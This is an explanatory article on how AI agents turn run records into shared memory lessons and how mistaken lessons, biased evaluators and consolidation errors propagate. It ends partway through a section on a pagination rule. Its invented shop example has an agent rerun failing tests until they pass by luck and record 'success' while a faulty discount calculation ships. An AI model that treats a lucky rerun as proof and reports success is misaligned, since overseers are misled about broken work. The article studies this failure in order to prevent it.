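# Turning AI agents' raw memories into shared knowledge, and how errors spread through it

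## What agents record, and what a shared store holds

Shared agent memory is a collection of written entries that several AI agents read before they act and usually add to. After an agent finishes a task, a language model reads the record of it and writes a short lesson, which a program stores where other agents can find it. Sharing lessons is meant to keep agents from solving the same problem twice. Mistaken lessons spread the same way as sound ones, so much of the research concerns how to make, check and correct entries as well as how to store them.

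An agent here is a large language model running inside a program that carries out the actions it requests, such as running a command, opening a web page or editing a file. The program gives the model a task, and the model responds with text that can request actions. The program returns the result of each action to the model as new text, and the cycle repeats until the agent finishes, fails or uses up its budget. The record of one attempt is a *run* (many papers write "trajectory" or "trace"). It contains the agent's actions, what the agent observed and how the attempt ended. Most runs also have an outcome label, usually just "success" or "failure".

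Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and they stay fixed while the agent works, so the model is the same after a run as before it. In the survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) present memory as the remedy, because developers cannot update the weights quickly. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2023) had already pointed out in *ExpeL* that retraining is expensive and can weaken a model's general abilities, and that the owners of the leading models kept the weights private. An agent therefore has to store its experience as text outside the model and read it back through the prompt.

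### Episodes and general knowledge

A run is an episodic record of what happened on one occasion, while general knowledge applies beyond that occasion. The psychologist Endel Tulving drew this distinction for human memory in 1972, and *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) traces it through older cognitive architectures to today's language-model agents.

*A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a worked example of turning an agent's record into reusable knowledge. A coding agent has to adapt a program to a new release of a library, which no longer contains a function the program uses. The agent first replaces the function everywhere. A targeted test passes, but the full test suite reveals new failures, so the agent undoes the change, writes a small adapter instead and reruns all the tests,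 which pass. The run contains incidental clutter, details that matter only to this program, and a method that would help elsewhere, which is to keep the repair local and run the full suite before trusting it. The survey treats the run as evidence of competence, which becomes reusable knowledge only after someone selects the useful part and states it in general terms.

That step loses information. A run preserves the circumstances in which an action worked, but it is long. A lesson fits in a sentence but reads as if it held everywhere, even when its scope, the set of situations in which it holds, is narrow. Researchers have not settled which form to store. *LifeMem* (2026) says that stores of whole runs carry over poorly to unfamiliar environments, though the remark comes from a review of earlier work that motivates a different design. In *Multi-Agent Transactive Memory*, Kim, He and colleagues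 (2026) stored whole runs, and agents that retrieved them performed better and took fewer steps, both in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation, and on the websites of the WebArena benchmark. The two claims are compatible, since ALFWorld draws its tasks from only six types and an old run there often closely resembles the new task.

Entries also differ in subject. Some record facts about an environment, such as which framework a project uses, and these go stale when the environment changes. Others record procedures, as written advice or as code that an agent can run. A procedure that worked last month can do damage if an agent replays it after the setting has changed. The rest record user preferences, which agents can infer too readily. *Agent memory*, an overview from the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), gives the example of a user who picks Python for one prototype, which does not establish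 a lasting preference for the language. A preference also applies to one person, so it seldom belongs in a store for many users. Ding and colleagues point out that all three kinds are often stored as text in the same database, distinguished only by a tag, and that nothing in the software prevents a procedure from overwriting a fact.

### Finding an entry by similarity

Many systems keep their entries in a vector store. An embedding model, itself a neural network, turns each text into a long list of numbers (a vector) in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The store keeps each vector beside its text. When a task arrives, the program embeds a description of it and looks for the nearest entries. A common measure of nearness is the cosine of the angle between the task's vector *u* and an entry's vector *v*:

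cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|)

The value is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The program adds the few highest-scoring entries to the agent's prompt.

The similarity score measures only resemblance, so an entry can match a task closely and still be false, out of date or true only on another machine. According to AAIF, similarity search can also return something related to a version number, filename or error code without finding the exact one, and ordinary keyword search often does better there. Besides vector stores, Hu and colleagues list plain text files, key-value stores, graphs that link entries by their relationships, and mixtures of these.

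### The loop

A little notation makes the whole cycle visible. Let *M* be the collection of runs. A distilling operator *D*, in practice a language model with instructions, turns the runs into entries *S*:

*S* = *D*(*M*)

When a new task *q* arrives, a retrieval operator *R* picks out relevant entries *m*. The agent, π, then chooses an action *a* on the basis of the task, those entries and its current observation *o*:

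*m* = *R*(*S*, *q*)  and  *a* = π(*o*, *m*, *q*)

A sequence of such actions makes a new run τ. It joins the collection, and the distiller works again:

*M*′ = *M* ∪ {τ}  and  *S*′ = *D*(*M*′)

Hu and colleagues split *D* into two operators. The formation operator extracts candidate entries from new material, and the evolution operator merges duplicates, settles conflicts and discards entries of little use. Both start from the existing store, so the system doesn't have to reread every old run.

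The new run τ depends on *m*, which came from *S*. From the second round on, the runs are no longer independent observations of the world, because earlier entries helped shape them.

Distilling a run into a lesson can lose important details even when no one is careless. In an invented example, a company uses several agents to maintain an online shop. Agent A corrects a spelling mistake on the checkout page and runs the checkout tests, which fail with the message "connection refused". A runs them again a minute later and they pass. The first attempt failed because the test database on that machine takes forty seconds to start. The run receives the label "success", and the distiller writes, "If the checkout tests fail, wait a minute and run them again," leaving out the error message and the machine.

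A week later agent B changes how the shop calculates discounts and introduces a timing fault that makes the same tests fail about half the time. Retrieval returns A's lesson because it is also about failing checkout tests. B waits and reruns the tests, which pass by luck, and finishes the task. Another "success" goes into *M*, and the distiller writes a lesson from it: "Checkout tests often fail on the first attempt and pass on the second." The store now has matching entries from two agents, and the shop is running a faulty discount calculation.

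### The systems of 2023

Most of these parts date from four projects in 2023, which largely served one agent's own memory. *Generative Agents* (2023) put 25 simulated characters in a small town, each with a private memory stream of everything it had perceived. Retrieval ranked memories by recency, cosine relevance and an importance score from 1 to 10 assigned by a language model. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) reports that most retrieval-based memory systems still use this scheme. The characters also wrote general reflections into their own streams, but news passed between them only in conversation. In *Reflexion* (2023), Shinn, Berman and colleagues had an agent write down why an attempt had failed and read the note before retrying the same task. The agent usually kept one to three notes. In a test on 100 questions, the notes raised the score by 8 percentage points beyond the gain from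 rereading the latest run. This is early evidence, from a small test, that a lesson can help more than the raw record.

ExpeL carried experience from task to task in two forms. It kept a vector store of runs, from which the agent retrieved similar successes as examples, and a list of general insights that a language model could add to, edit, upvote or downvote. Each insight started with a count of two and was deleted when the count reached zero. Zhao and colleagues took this precaution because even successful runs can mislead. In *Voyager*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) stored working programs for the game Minecraft in a library. They also gave the library to AutoGPT, a different agent, which had failed all twelve attempts at four unfamiliar tasks. With the library, AutoGPT succeeded in four of twelve attempts. Voyager succeeded in eleven without its library, so the stored programs closed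 only part of the gap between the two agents.

### Who shares the store

The smallest kind of shared store serves one team. Tencent's Team Memory, part of an open-source project whose stable version 2.0.0 Open Source For You's *Tencent Cloud Open Sources TencentDB Agent Memory v2.0* (2026) dates to 3 August, is a product of this kind. According to Tencent Cloud's *TencentDB Agent Memory Tops 20,000 GitHub Stars in 90 Days* (2026), a press release, it holds four types of asset:

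- Chat Memory, which organises past conversations with agents;
- an LLM-Wiki, made from project documents, that agents can query in ordinary language;
- a Code Graph of the structure of the team's code and of which parts call which;
- Skills, or procedures that the system distils from successfully completed work such as a troubleshooting session.

An agent that fixes bugs can load mainly the Code Graph, past troubleshooting and relevant Skills, while one that analyses requirements can load the wiki and earlier discussions. Team members can review a Skill before sharing it. The system records each item's owner, version, status and usage, and owners can set access to an item from private to team-wide. Tencent Cloud gives no procedure for correcting a wrong Skill and no measurements of whether agents work better with the product. A rule that Skills must come from successful work would not have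 kept out agent A's lesson, because A's run succeeded.

A store for a whole organisation serves agents that work for different users, so it needs rules for who can read what. The memory software Mem0 has separate layers for a conversation, a session, a user and the organisation. AAIF also describes Collaborative Memory, a research design with private and shared tiers, in which permissions can change over time and every stored fragment carries its lineage, the record of where it came from. *MemCo* (2026) separates private from shared memory by content. Each agent keeps its own cases and reflections, and only abstract records can become candidates for global memory, such as the rule that a compatible cleaning tool can clean a cleanable object. This keeps the details of individual cases from leaking, but a reader who doubts a rule cannot look up the case behind it.

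Kim and colleagues designed their store for an open population of agents. Producer agents deposit runs, and consumer agents retrieve them much as people use a search engine. The two groups don't coordinate and aren't trained together. They may have different models and owners, and no way to ask each other questions. Stores of this kind are still mostly found in research, and AAIF judges the same to be true of shared memory in general.

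### When the reader did not write the entry

An agent with fixed weights doesn't remember writing its own notes, but it still has the setting in which it wrote them. In Reflexion, the reader had the same model and tools as the writer and was retrying the same task, so even a vague note could make sense. A reader elsewhere has only the note's text, so Agent B could not have known that A's tests had failed because of a database connection.

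The setting includes the model. In *MemCollab*, Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter (7B) model memory from its own runs and, separately, from the runs of a 32-billion-parameter model in the same family. The scores are percentages of problems solved on two mathematics and two coding benchmarks.

| Memory given to the 7B model | MATH500 | GSM8K | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
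| None | 52.2 | 85.4 | 47.9 | 42.7 |
| From its own runs | 60.0 | 86.2 | 50.2 | 42.7 |
| From the 32B model's runs | 50.6 | 86.6 | 48.6 | 34.1 |

The larger model improved on all four benchmarks when it used memory from its own runs, and its HumanEval score rose from 68.3 to 79.3. Memory from the larger model lowered the smaller model's HumanEval score by more than eight points. It also slightly lowered the smaller model's MATH500 score, but slightly raised its scores on GSM8K and MBPP. Both models are small by 2026 standards, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current ones. Tencent Cloud says a team's accumulated experience stays "fully compatible" when the underlying model changes, but these results suggest that the old entries may not help the new model even though it can read them.

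In *Rosetta Memory*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that outputs diverged more as they raised the number of models working from the same context from two to seven. Answers also differed when they reworded one memory and gave the variants to different models. Their tests used questions that need several steps of reasoning, with models passing memory to each other within a single task. This is a milder case than a store that unrelated agents consult months later.

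Sharing also exposes more agents to each note. A wrong note in a private memory harms one agent's later work, but in a shared store it can reach every agent whose task resembles the original. Correct notes also reach more agents, which is the reason to share them.

Finally, copies can look like independent agreement. The shop's store has entries from two agents reporting that checkout tests pass on a second attempt, but B reran the tests because it was following A's lesson. Merging the two entries would make this even harder to see. Ding and colleagues use the term "corroboration laundering" for when a summary collapses many sourced records into one without sources, so that nobody can tell five separate observations from one observation repeated four times. To detect the repetition, the company would need a record that A's lesson was in B's prompt.

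## Extracting lessons from a single run

The checkout lesson went wrong at extraction, when the distiller left out the error message and the machine. Developers try to prevent such losses by splitting extraction into steps and giving the language model separate instructions for each.

### From run to lesson

*Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (Fang, Isahagian and colleagues at IBM Research, 2026) describes a full procedure for extracting lessons from a run. A program first records the run, including the agent's written reasoning, its actions and their results. A language model then sorts the reasoning into analysis, planning, checking and reflection. The reasoning matters because a log of actions shows that the agent used a command but not that it had assumed the command would work.

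Next, the system labels the run's outcome. If an automatic test exists, the system uses its result. Otherwise, a language model infers the outcome from the agent's own remarks, such as an admission that something went wrong. The model can't catch a mistake this way if the agent missed it. Agent B believed it had finished its task, so its remarks would also have led to the label "success".

The system then splits the run into subtasks. For the request "Name the artist most recommended to me on Spotify", the subtasks are finding the right commands, logging in, retrieving the recommendations page by page and working out which artist appears most often. The model writes two to four lessons for each subtask. A lesson about logging in can help with an unrelated task, such as changing an alarm on a phone.

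To find the decisive steps, the model works backwards from the outcome, looking for the immediate cause, the recent decisions that made it possible and the root cause. For example, when a checkout fails because there is no payment method, the immediate cause is the refused checkout command. The root cause may be the agent's assumption, many steps earlier, that the customer had a card on file.

The model can now write the lesson. The lesson's main fields are a trigger (when to apply it), the advice, the purpose and the concrete steps. It also includes the ID of its source run. One of the IBM lessons has the trigger "When checkout or payment operations fail". The advice is to look up the configured payment methods, add one if there are none, and only then retry. The lesson also gives simply retrying, which was the advice in agent A's lesson, as a negative example.

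Systems differ on whether to store the reasons behind a lesson. *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) describes a system that stores a rationale, supporting evidence and a confidence rating with each lesson. The prompt for failed runs in *Ask Only When Needed* (2026) requires a condition for use but forbids explaining why the earlier attempt failed. Omitting the explanation saves space, but a later reader cannot tell whether the diagnosis was sound or a guess.

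The last step removes names and values specific to one run. Fang and colleagues turn "Retrieve Spotify password for john.doe@email.com" into "Retrieve service account credentials". *Auto-Dreamer* (2026) reproduces a prompt for failed runs that allows at most three lessons and bans product names, search queries and literal text from the task. For agents that control robot arms, *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (Yao, Zou and colleagues, 2026) asks the model to treat measured coordinates as evidence from one scene, not as commands to replay in another. Such rules can remove too much. If a model applied the ban on literal text strictly, it would also delete "connection refused", the only clue to when agent A's lesson applied.

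### What different runs can teach

Fang and colleagues distinguish several kinds of run. In a clean success, the agent finishes without errors or wasted steps, and the lesson is to repeat what it did, such as checking the cart, the address and the payment method before checkout. The run shows that the whole sequence worked, but some steps may have been unnecessary. In an inefficient success, the agent takes a slow route, such as removing items from a cart one at a time, and the lesson is to empty the cart with a single command. Since the agent never tried that command, the advice depends on the model's information about what the software offers.

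A recovery is more informative because the run contains a failure and a success in almost the same setting. For example, an agent tries to check out, gets an error, adds a payment method and succeeds on the next attempt. A recovery can still mislead if something else changed between the attempts. Agent A's run looked like a recovery, but the tests passed because the database had finished starting. A complete failure contains no working attempt, so any remedy the model proposes is untested.

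The IBM team tested the lessons on AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated applications such as email and shopping, using GPT-4.1 both as the agent and to write the lessons. AppWorld groups similar tasks into scenarios, typically of three tasks, and an agent must complete every task to complete the scenario. On tasks that had not contributed any lessons, the configuration with the best scenario score raised completed scenarios from 50.0% to 64.3% and completed tasks from 69.6% to 73.2%. Among the hardest scenarios, the completion rate rose from 19.1% to 47.6%, which corresponds to an increase from 4 to 10 out of 21. This largest gain therefore comes from only six scenarios, and the paper gives no error bars.

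Lessons sometimes lowered the agent's completion rate. When the system used lessons from only the three most similar earlier tasks, the agent completed 66.7% of tasks, fewer than it did without lessons. On the easiest of the tasks that the lessons came from, its completion rate fell from 100% without lessons to 94.4% with them.

These tests do not show which kinds of run supplied the useful lessons. *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* reports a more direct comparison. Its system draws lessons from both success and failure in every run, because a successful run can contain failed steps and a failed run can contain good ones. In the test, GPT-5.5 had to find tools with a search command, choose among them and call them with the right parameters. The model that wrote the lessons had no access to the correct answers. Each row of the table covers the same 720 tasks.

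| Lessons in the prompt | Needed tools found | Correct tool calls | Turns per task | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.2% | 50.5% | 6.1 | 68.1% |
| From failures | 81.0% | 49.0% | 6.3 | 71.0% |
| From successes | 78.7% | 56.2% | 5.4 | 72.2% |
| From both | 81.1% | 53.7% | 5.5 | 73.2% |

Lessons from failures helped the agent find more of the tools it needed, while lessons from successes reduced wasted calls. In one task with three parts, the agent without lessons made a single broad search, found only a dictionary and invented links for another part. With both kinds of lesson, it searched for each part separately. All three sets of lessons raised the share of correct answers, but the differences among them were not statistically significant. A store that accepts only successful work, such as Tencent's Skills, may therefore leave agents finding fewer of the tools they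 need, though this experiment does not show that they would get fewer answers right.

### Facts and procedures in PlugMem

The lessons so far are all advice, but runs also contain facts. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PlugMem*, built a memory that extracts the two separately. The system first rewrites each step of a run in a standard form:

*e*ₜ = (*o*ₜ, *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *r*ₜ, *g*ₜ)

Here *o* is what the agent observed at step *t*, *s* is the agent's state, *a* is the action, *g* is the subgoal behind the action and *r* is a reward, a score for how well the action served that subgoal. A language model fills in the state, the subgoal and the reward. The system starts a new segment where the subgoals of two neighbouring steps differ enough in meaning.

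The model extracts facts from the steps as short statements, each with a few concepts that help to find it later. It also writes an intent and a prescription for each segment. For example, if the intent is to find an item's lowest price, the prescription is to search for the item, sort the results by price and check the variants. A language model also scores how well each segment achieved its intent. Every fact and prescription links to the steps it came from, so a developer who doubts one can check those steps.

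Microsoft Research's *From raw interaction to reusable knowledge*, an article about PlugMem, says that raw logs fill up with irrelevant material, so more memory can make an agent less effective. On LongMemEval, a benchmark of questions about long conversations, PlugMem answered 75.1% correctly using an average of 363 tokens (words or parts of words) of memory. Retrieving raw passages scored 63.6% with about ten times as many tokens. When Yang and colleagues removed the conversion into facts and prescriptions, PlugMem's score fell to 62.8%. On WebArena shopping tasks that the agent had not practised, PlugMem raised the success rate from 43.6% to 58.4%. Some of that gain came from human demonstrations that the researchers had added to the memory; without them, the rate was 52.3%.

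They also measured how memory changed the probability *P* that the model assigned to the correct next action, *a*\*:

gain = log₂ [*P*(*a*\* with memory) / *P*(*a*\* without memory)]

A positive gain means memory made the correct action more likely. On WebArena, an earlier system that stores workflows from successful runs had a negative gain overall, so being short and general is not enough to make an entry useful.

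PlugMem's links record where each entry came from, but the reward for each step is still a language model's judgment. If the model credits the wrong action, the system will store the wrong cause, even though the record is well organised.

### One label for many actions

An outcome label gives one yes-or-no answer, but identifying one faulty step among 30 takes about five (log₂ 30 ≈ 4.9). The distiller therefore has to find most of the information it needs in the text of the run. It must work out which of many actions deserve credit or blame for a result that arrives only at the end, a task machine-learning researchers call the credit-assignment problem.

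*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) tested how well language models can find the step where a run went wrong. It used 311 runs of a text-game agent, each 30 steps long. The benchmark's developers had inserted one error into each run. GPT-4.1 found the faulty step in 58.8% of runs, Claude Sonnet 5 in 57.2% and o3 in 56.3%. Another benchmark included 55 failures that agents had produced on their own, and GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each located 54.5% of these.

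Higher scores can be misleading. A simple word classifier that read each step in isolation found all 311 inserted errors, because the insertion had left traces in the wording. The agent's written reasoning also almost always stopped right after the error. Models trained on these runs learned to rely on the missing reasoning and scored at least 99.7%. Their scores fell by between 31 and 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao filled the gap with ordinary reasoning.

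Part of the difficulty is that the consequences of an error often stand out more than the error itself, which Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, call downstream contamination. In one of their examples, an agent clicks the wrong link at step 12 and lands on an irrelevant page, and its attempts to recover go wrong as well. A distiller that picks the most obvious failure would write a lesson about recovering, when the agent needed one about choosing the link. Their method gives each step *i* a suspicion score *S*ᵢ and then adds some of the suspicion that falls on later steps:

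*S*′ᵢ = *S*ᵢ + γ*B*ᵢ

*B*ᵢ is the average score of the later steps, weighted by how strongly each depends on step *i*, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. The method estimates the dependence from a language model's attention, its internal weighting of earlier text. With a 9B model, the method found the decisive step in 47.6% of runs from automatically designed agent teams and 34.5% of runs from a hand-designed team. The best earlier methods reached 39.7% and 21.8% with the same model.

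Sometimes there is no single right answer. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that three experts who marked the faulty steps in 289 logs from teams of agents differed in up to about 60% of cases. One expert might think the team should have searched the web first, while another accepts that it began by writing code. Such differences could explain some of the low scores on natural failures, but they explain much less where developers inserted the error and so knew its location.

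### Ruling out lessons by comparison

Another invented case from the online shop shows how many lessons can be drawn from one failure. Agent C has to load 400 new prices. Late one evening, it splits the price file into four parts of 100 rows and uploads them all at once. The shop rejects the third part with the message "conflict". C retries three times and gives up, and the run is labeled "failure".

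The next morning agent D gets the same file. D also splits it into four parts of 100 rows, but uploads them one after another, and the shop accepts them all. The table lists five lessons a distiller could have written from C's run, and what D's run adds.

| Lesson from C's failure | After D's success |
|---|---|
| Upload the file whole, because splitting it causes conflicts. | Ruled out: D split the file. |
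| Use smaller parts, because 100 rows are too many. | Ruled out: D's parts had 100 rows. |
| Upload the parts one at a time. | Still possible |
| Upload in the morning, because an evening stock count locks the prices. | Still possible |
| Keep retrying, because the conflict clears by itself. | Untested: D met no conflict. |

The first two lessons give opposite advice, yet either would explain C's failure. D's run rules out both, because a condition present in both runs can't by itself explain why only one failed. An agent could separate the third from the fourth by uploading all the parts at once on another morning. A conflict would count against the evening explanation, and a success would show that simultaneous uploads don't cause conflicts on their own. This assumes that the shop behaves consistently. If conflicts happen at random, D may only have been lucky, and the company would need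 several runs of each kind.

*Ask Only When Needed* describes a method in which a language model compares a better and a worse run of the same task, finds where they diverge and writes a rule from the difference. The instructions in *Trace2Skill* (2026) require a further test. The model must correct the output based on the suspected cause of the failure, evaluate it again and revise the diagnosis if the output still fails. This test gives much better evidence than a plausible explanation alone, but it requires a correct answer to check against, which agents often lack in real work.

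Repeated practice also lets a model correct its lessons. Yao and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra rewrite its notes after each of up to 15 practice attempts at a robot task, using the result of that attempt. In 510 test scenes, with the notes frozen, success rose from 46.7% to 81.7%. The comparison does not separate the value of correcting lessons from the value of having more experience to write about.

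### A false belief about stacking blocks

An agent can also mislead itself through its own notes. *Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026) studied 13 separate agents, called Eko, on a simulated island with blocks, a rock and a ring. Each used Claude Opus 4.7 and spent thirty hours there with no assigned task. Every hour the program cleared the agent's context and reset the island, so only the agent's files carried over, mainly a log of events and a file of general knowledge.

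The researchers then gave four one-hour tasks to the 13 agents and to 13 newcomers with empty memory files. Experience generally helped. Eight of the experienced agents built more than two towers of five blocks, compared with two of the newcomers. But when the task was to build the tallest single tower, two of the experienced agents stacked only four blocks, fewer than any newcomer.

Agent 7 was among the weakest builders. It had wrongly written in its notes that the Place command could not stack blocks reliably and that it should throw them instead. The researchers erased every mention of this from both files, then ran the original and edited versions five times each on all four tasks. The edited version built significantly taller towers, according to a two-sided Mann–Whitney U test, which compares how the scores of two groups rank. Erasing a true lesson provides a useful check on the method.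 Agent 2 had learned to make extra blocks by throwing the rock hard, and when the researchers erased this from its notes, its average fell from six five-block towers to two.

Beliefs like Agent 7's are easy to form on the island. Another agent recorded as fact that it could not place the rock, and later succeeded by trying a greater height. An agent that tries a method with a wrong number can conclude that the method itself doesn't work. Once it writes that down, it avoids the method and so collects no evidence against the note.

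The project's web page, also titled *Is this Machine Playing?*, reports that a false belief about placing blocks cut one agent's tower count by an order of magnitude. The paper's significant result concerns the height of a single tower, so it doesn't confirm that figure. The five runs also repeat one agent's history, so they don't show how often such beliefs arise, though they are good evidence that this belief harmed this agent. Cloos and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that agents could correct one another by sharing their discoveries.

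### When the evaluator is biased

Careful extraction offers little protection if the evaluator is biased, because the evaluator decides which runs count as good. If it favours long answers, most of the "successes" will be long, and a distiller may conclude that length is a virtue. Liu (2026), in *Memory Contagion*, tested whether such a preference reaches later agents. The biased evaluator scores a run τ as follows:

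*E*_biased(τ) = *E*_clean(τ) + α*b*(τ)

The term *b* measures the favoured feature, such as length relative to the average, and α sets the strength of the bias. For each question, an agent wrote four answers, and the one with the highest score went into the store. A second agent then worked with entries from that store in its prompt. Liu compared its results with those the same agent produced using a store filled by an unbiased evaluator. He measured the difference as the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of evaluator scores, which is roughly the average amount by which one set would have to shift to match the other.

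On the oldest model in the study, DeepSeek V4-Chat, length bias produced a distance of 13.18 when the store kept the runs without loss. When a language model merged and summarised them, the distance fell to 2.03 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 3.30). Summaries shorten text, which probably removes much of this bias. On two newer models, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the distance was 0.00, though the Claude result comes from a single run. Liu also tested an authority bias, in favour of phrases such as "studies show", and found a distance of 0.00 in all 15 controlled runs.

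These results don't support the paper's description of contagion as a critical vulnerability in current memory designs. The abstract still gives a distance of 11.45 for authority bias, which comes from one exploratory run that Liu could not reproduce. It also states that no safe level of contamination appeared, because stores with only 20% biased entries had an effect. The evidence for this comes from the older model for length bias and from the run that did not replicate for authority bias. The size of the main effect is also hard to interpret. Liu defines evaluator scores as lying between 0 and 1, and two sets of such scores can't be more than 1 apart, so 13.18 must be on some other scale.

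The remaining evidence suggests that one preference can pass through stored runs to a later agent on one model. The zeros on the newer models are weak evidence that those models are immune, because the biased evaluator chose answers only slightly longer than the unbiased one did, averaging 298 words versus 290.

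## Merging lessons from many runs

A distiller that reads one run at a time records the same lesson again whenever another run repeats it. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of pagination, where software returns a long list one page at a time. An agent learns on five tasks that it has to request every page, and the store gains five versions of one lesson. If retrieval returns the five entries closest to a new task, they may all be about pagination, leaving no room for a lesson about logging in. Developers therefore add consolidation, a step in which a language model merges, rewrites or removes lessons.

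### Merging without losing lessons

Jayaram and colleagues work at IBM, and their study describes altk-evolve, an open-source library that builds on the extraction procedure of Fang and colleagues. IBM uses it in its CUGA agent and in watsonx Orchestrate, a platform for business assistants. The library consolidates lessons in four steps:

1. It embeds the lessons and groups those with similar vectors.
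2. A language model merges lessons within a group, but only if following one amounts to following the other.
3. Each resulting rule records its support, the number of lessons behind it, and whether they came from successes, failures or both.
4. Any lesson that the model leaves out goes into the store unchanged.

A program then checks the arithmetic. If there were *N* lessons and rule *j* has support *s*ⱼ, the supports must add up to the original number:

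Σⱼ *s*ⱼ = *N*

With DeepSeek-V3.2, 147 runs produced 290 lessons, 228 from successes and 62 from failures. Consolidation turned these into 191 rules. Of the rules, 144 had a support of one, meaning each came from a single lesson. The other 47 combined the remaining 146 lessons, about three each. Checking that the support counts add up to 290 can catch a lesson that has disappeared or that the system has counted twice, but not one that the model merged into the wrong rule.

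IBM added the check after two bugs. An early version rebuilt each merged rule's record from a fixed list of fields that left out support, so the counts were lost without an error message. Another version counted a lesson twice whenever the language model repeated that lesson's number. The library later selects rules by their support and the tasks they came from, which it cannot do if consolidation has dropped those fields.

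The grouping step needs a threshold for how similar two lessons must be. Fang and colleagues use a model to remove names and other specifics from the subtask descriptions, then group those with a cosine similarity of about 0.85 or more. *Marginal Advantage Accumulation for Memory-Driven Agent Self-Evolution* (2026) shows that a stricter threshold can make a system lose advice that works. In a household simulation, the advice "switch container when no target in current" had a similarity of 0.87 to an existing entry. At a threshold of 0.85, the two merged, and the combined entry collected eight measurements of how much the advice helped, enough for the system to select it. At 0.90, they stayed separate, and neither collected enough measurements to be selected.

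Similar vectors don't guarantee that two lessons agree. "Upload the parts one at a time" and "upload the parts all at once" share most of their words but give opposite advice, so a language model has to compare the lessons themselves. When lessons in a group conflict, Fang and colleagues' system prefers those from successful runs. In the online shop, agent A's run was labelled "success", so the system would prefer A's advice to wait and rerun the checkout tests over a lesson from a failed run that gave a timing fault as the cause.

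Some systems test a merge before accepting it. *MEMOIR* (2026) uses three differently worded prompts to ask a language model whether the merged text has lost anything, and checks that searches can still find the original content. It avoids merging entries that are often useful together but share little wording, since they probably hold different steps of one answer. A merged entry takes the date of its newest source, so old advice can look recent. *XSkill* (2026) describes a simpler design, in which a model combines similar entries and the system then removes the originals, so nobody can restore them from the store if the merged text is wrong.

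### How much memory a model can use

IBM's first consolidation prompt asked for a small set of highly relevant rules. The model wrote 12, and they read well. On 168 AppWorld tasks that had not been used to produce lessons, those 12 rules raised DeepSeek-V3.2's completion rate by 2.9 percentage points, compared with 4.1 points for a set of 19, 5.9 for a set of 47, and 9.5 for the full set of 191. The full set also raised the share of scenarios completed from 64.3% to 80.4%.

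Jayaram and colleagues attribute the difference to the 144 single lessons, which a summariser tends to drop because each came up only once. A lesson from one run can be worth keeping. In an example from watsonx Orchestrate, an assistant submitted an expense claim twice because the receipt was in an image format that needed converting first. An assistant with a lesson from that run later received a receipt in a different image format, converted it to PDF and avoided a duplicate claim, which matters more than saving a few steps when an action moves money.

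The best amount of memory varied by model. Each model in the table extracted and merged its own lessons. The figures are percentages of AppWorld tasks completed.

| Model | No memory | All its rules | Best amount tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 95.2 (207 rules) | The same |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.5 | Not tested | 94.6 (12 rules) |
| GLM-5 | 87.5 | 87.5 (72 rules) | The same |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.8 | 89.3 (191 rules) | The same |
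| Gemma-4-31B | 63.4 | 64.6 (87 rules) | The same |
| gpt-oss-120b | 39.9 | 51.2 (199 rules) | 55.4 (about 29 rules) |

The weakest model, gpt-oss-120b, did best with a small core of well-supported rules plus a few from similar tasks. It averaged 55.4% over two runs (56.0% and 54.8%), compared with 53.6% using only the 24 core rules. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 4.1 points from a 12-rule summary, so a summary can help, though nobody tested whether that model's full set would have done better. The team had no separate tasks for choosing the best number of rules, so it used the test tasks, which somewhat inflates the scores in the last column. The column for all rules doesn't have this problem, because the team chose that configuration before any test.

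Chance also affected these scores a lot. When the team repeated identical DeepSeek runs, about 32 of the 168 tasks switched between success and failure, although the total barely changed. Jayaram and colleagues treat differences of less than about five tasks as noise, but that threshold may be too low. If each of the 32 changes were independent and equally likely to go either way, the totals of two identical runs would typically differ by √32, or about 5.7 tasks. DeepSeek's full set beat no memory by 16 tasks, which is unlikely to be due to chance. It beat the 12-rule summary by 11, which is reasonable evidence that the summary lost something useful. Adding the 144 single lessons to the 47 merged rules, however, gained only six tasks. gpt-oss-120b succeeded on seven more tasks with 29 rules than with 199, which is only weak evidence that less capable models need less memory.

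A later test supports the result for strong models. The team ran each configuration twice with GLM-5.3-Flash in the CUGA agent. The full set of 164 rules raised the share of tasks completed from 87.8% to 93.2%, an increase of about nine tasks, and both runs with memory beat both runs without it. A subset of 29 rules reached only 88.4%. With GPT-4.1 in the same agent, the full set added 1.4 points, which is within the noise. An earlier trial in CUGA had found no significant effect because an unnoticed bug had stopped the agent from writing anything to memory.

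Other researchers have also found that having more memories does not always help agents. In *Decocted Experience Improves Test-Time Inference in LLM Agents*, Shen, Zha and colleagues (2026) grouped lessons and kept only the most typical one in each group, without rewriting it. A store of intermediate size worked better than the full one, even though the full store returned entries more similar to the task. The researchers suggest that very similar entries leave the agent with too few different strategies. In *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026), teams of agents scored highest with two memories per task and role on a planning benchmark and one on a coding benchmark.

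Extra rules also cost money because the program resends them to the model at every step. DeepSeek's 191 rules increased the tokens used per task by 78%, and the 47 merged rules increased them by 27%.

### The pagination rule

One of IBM's best-supported rules was wrong as written. Many runs had produced a lesson about pagination, and the merged rule was to "loop until fewer than the page limit are returned". The reasoning is that a page with fewer items than the limit must be the last one.

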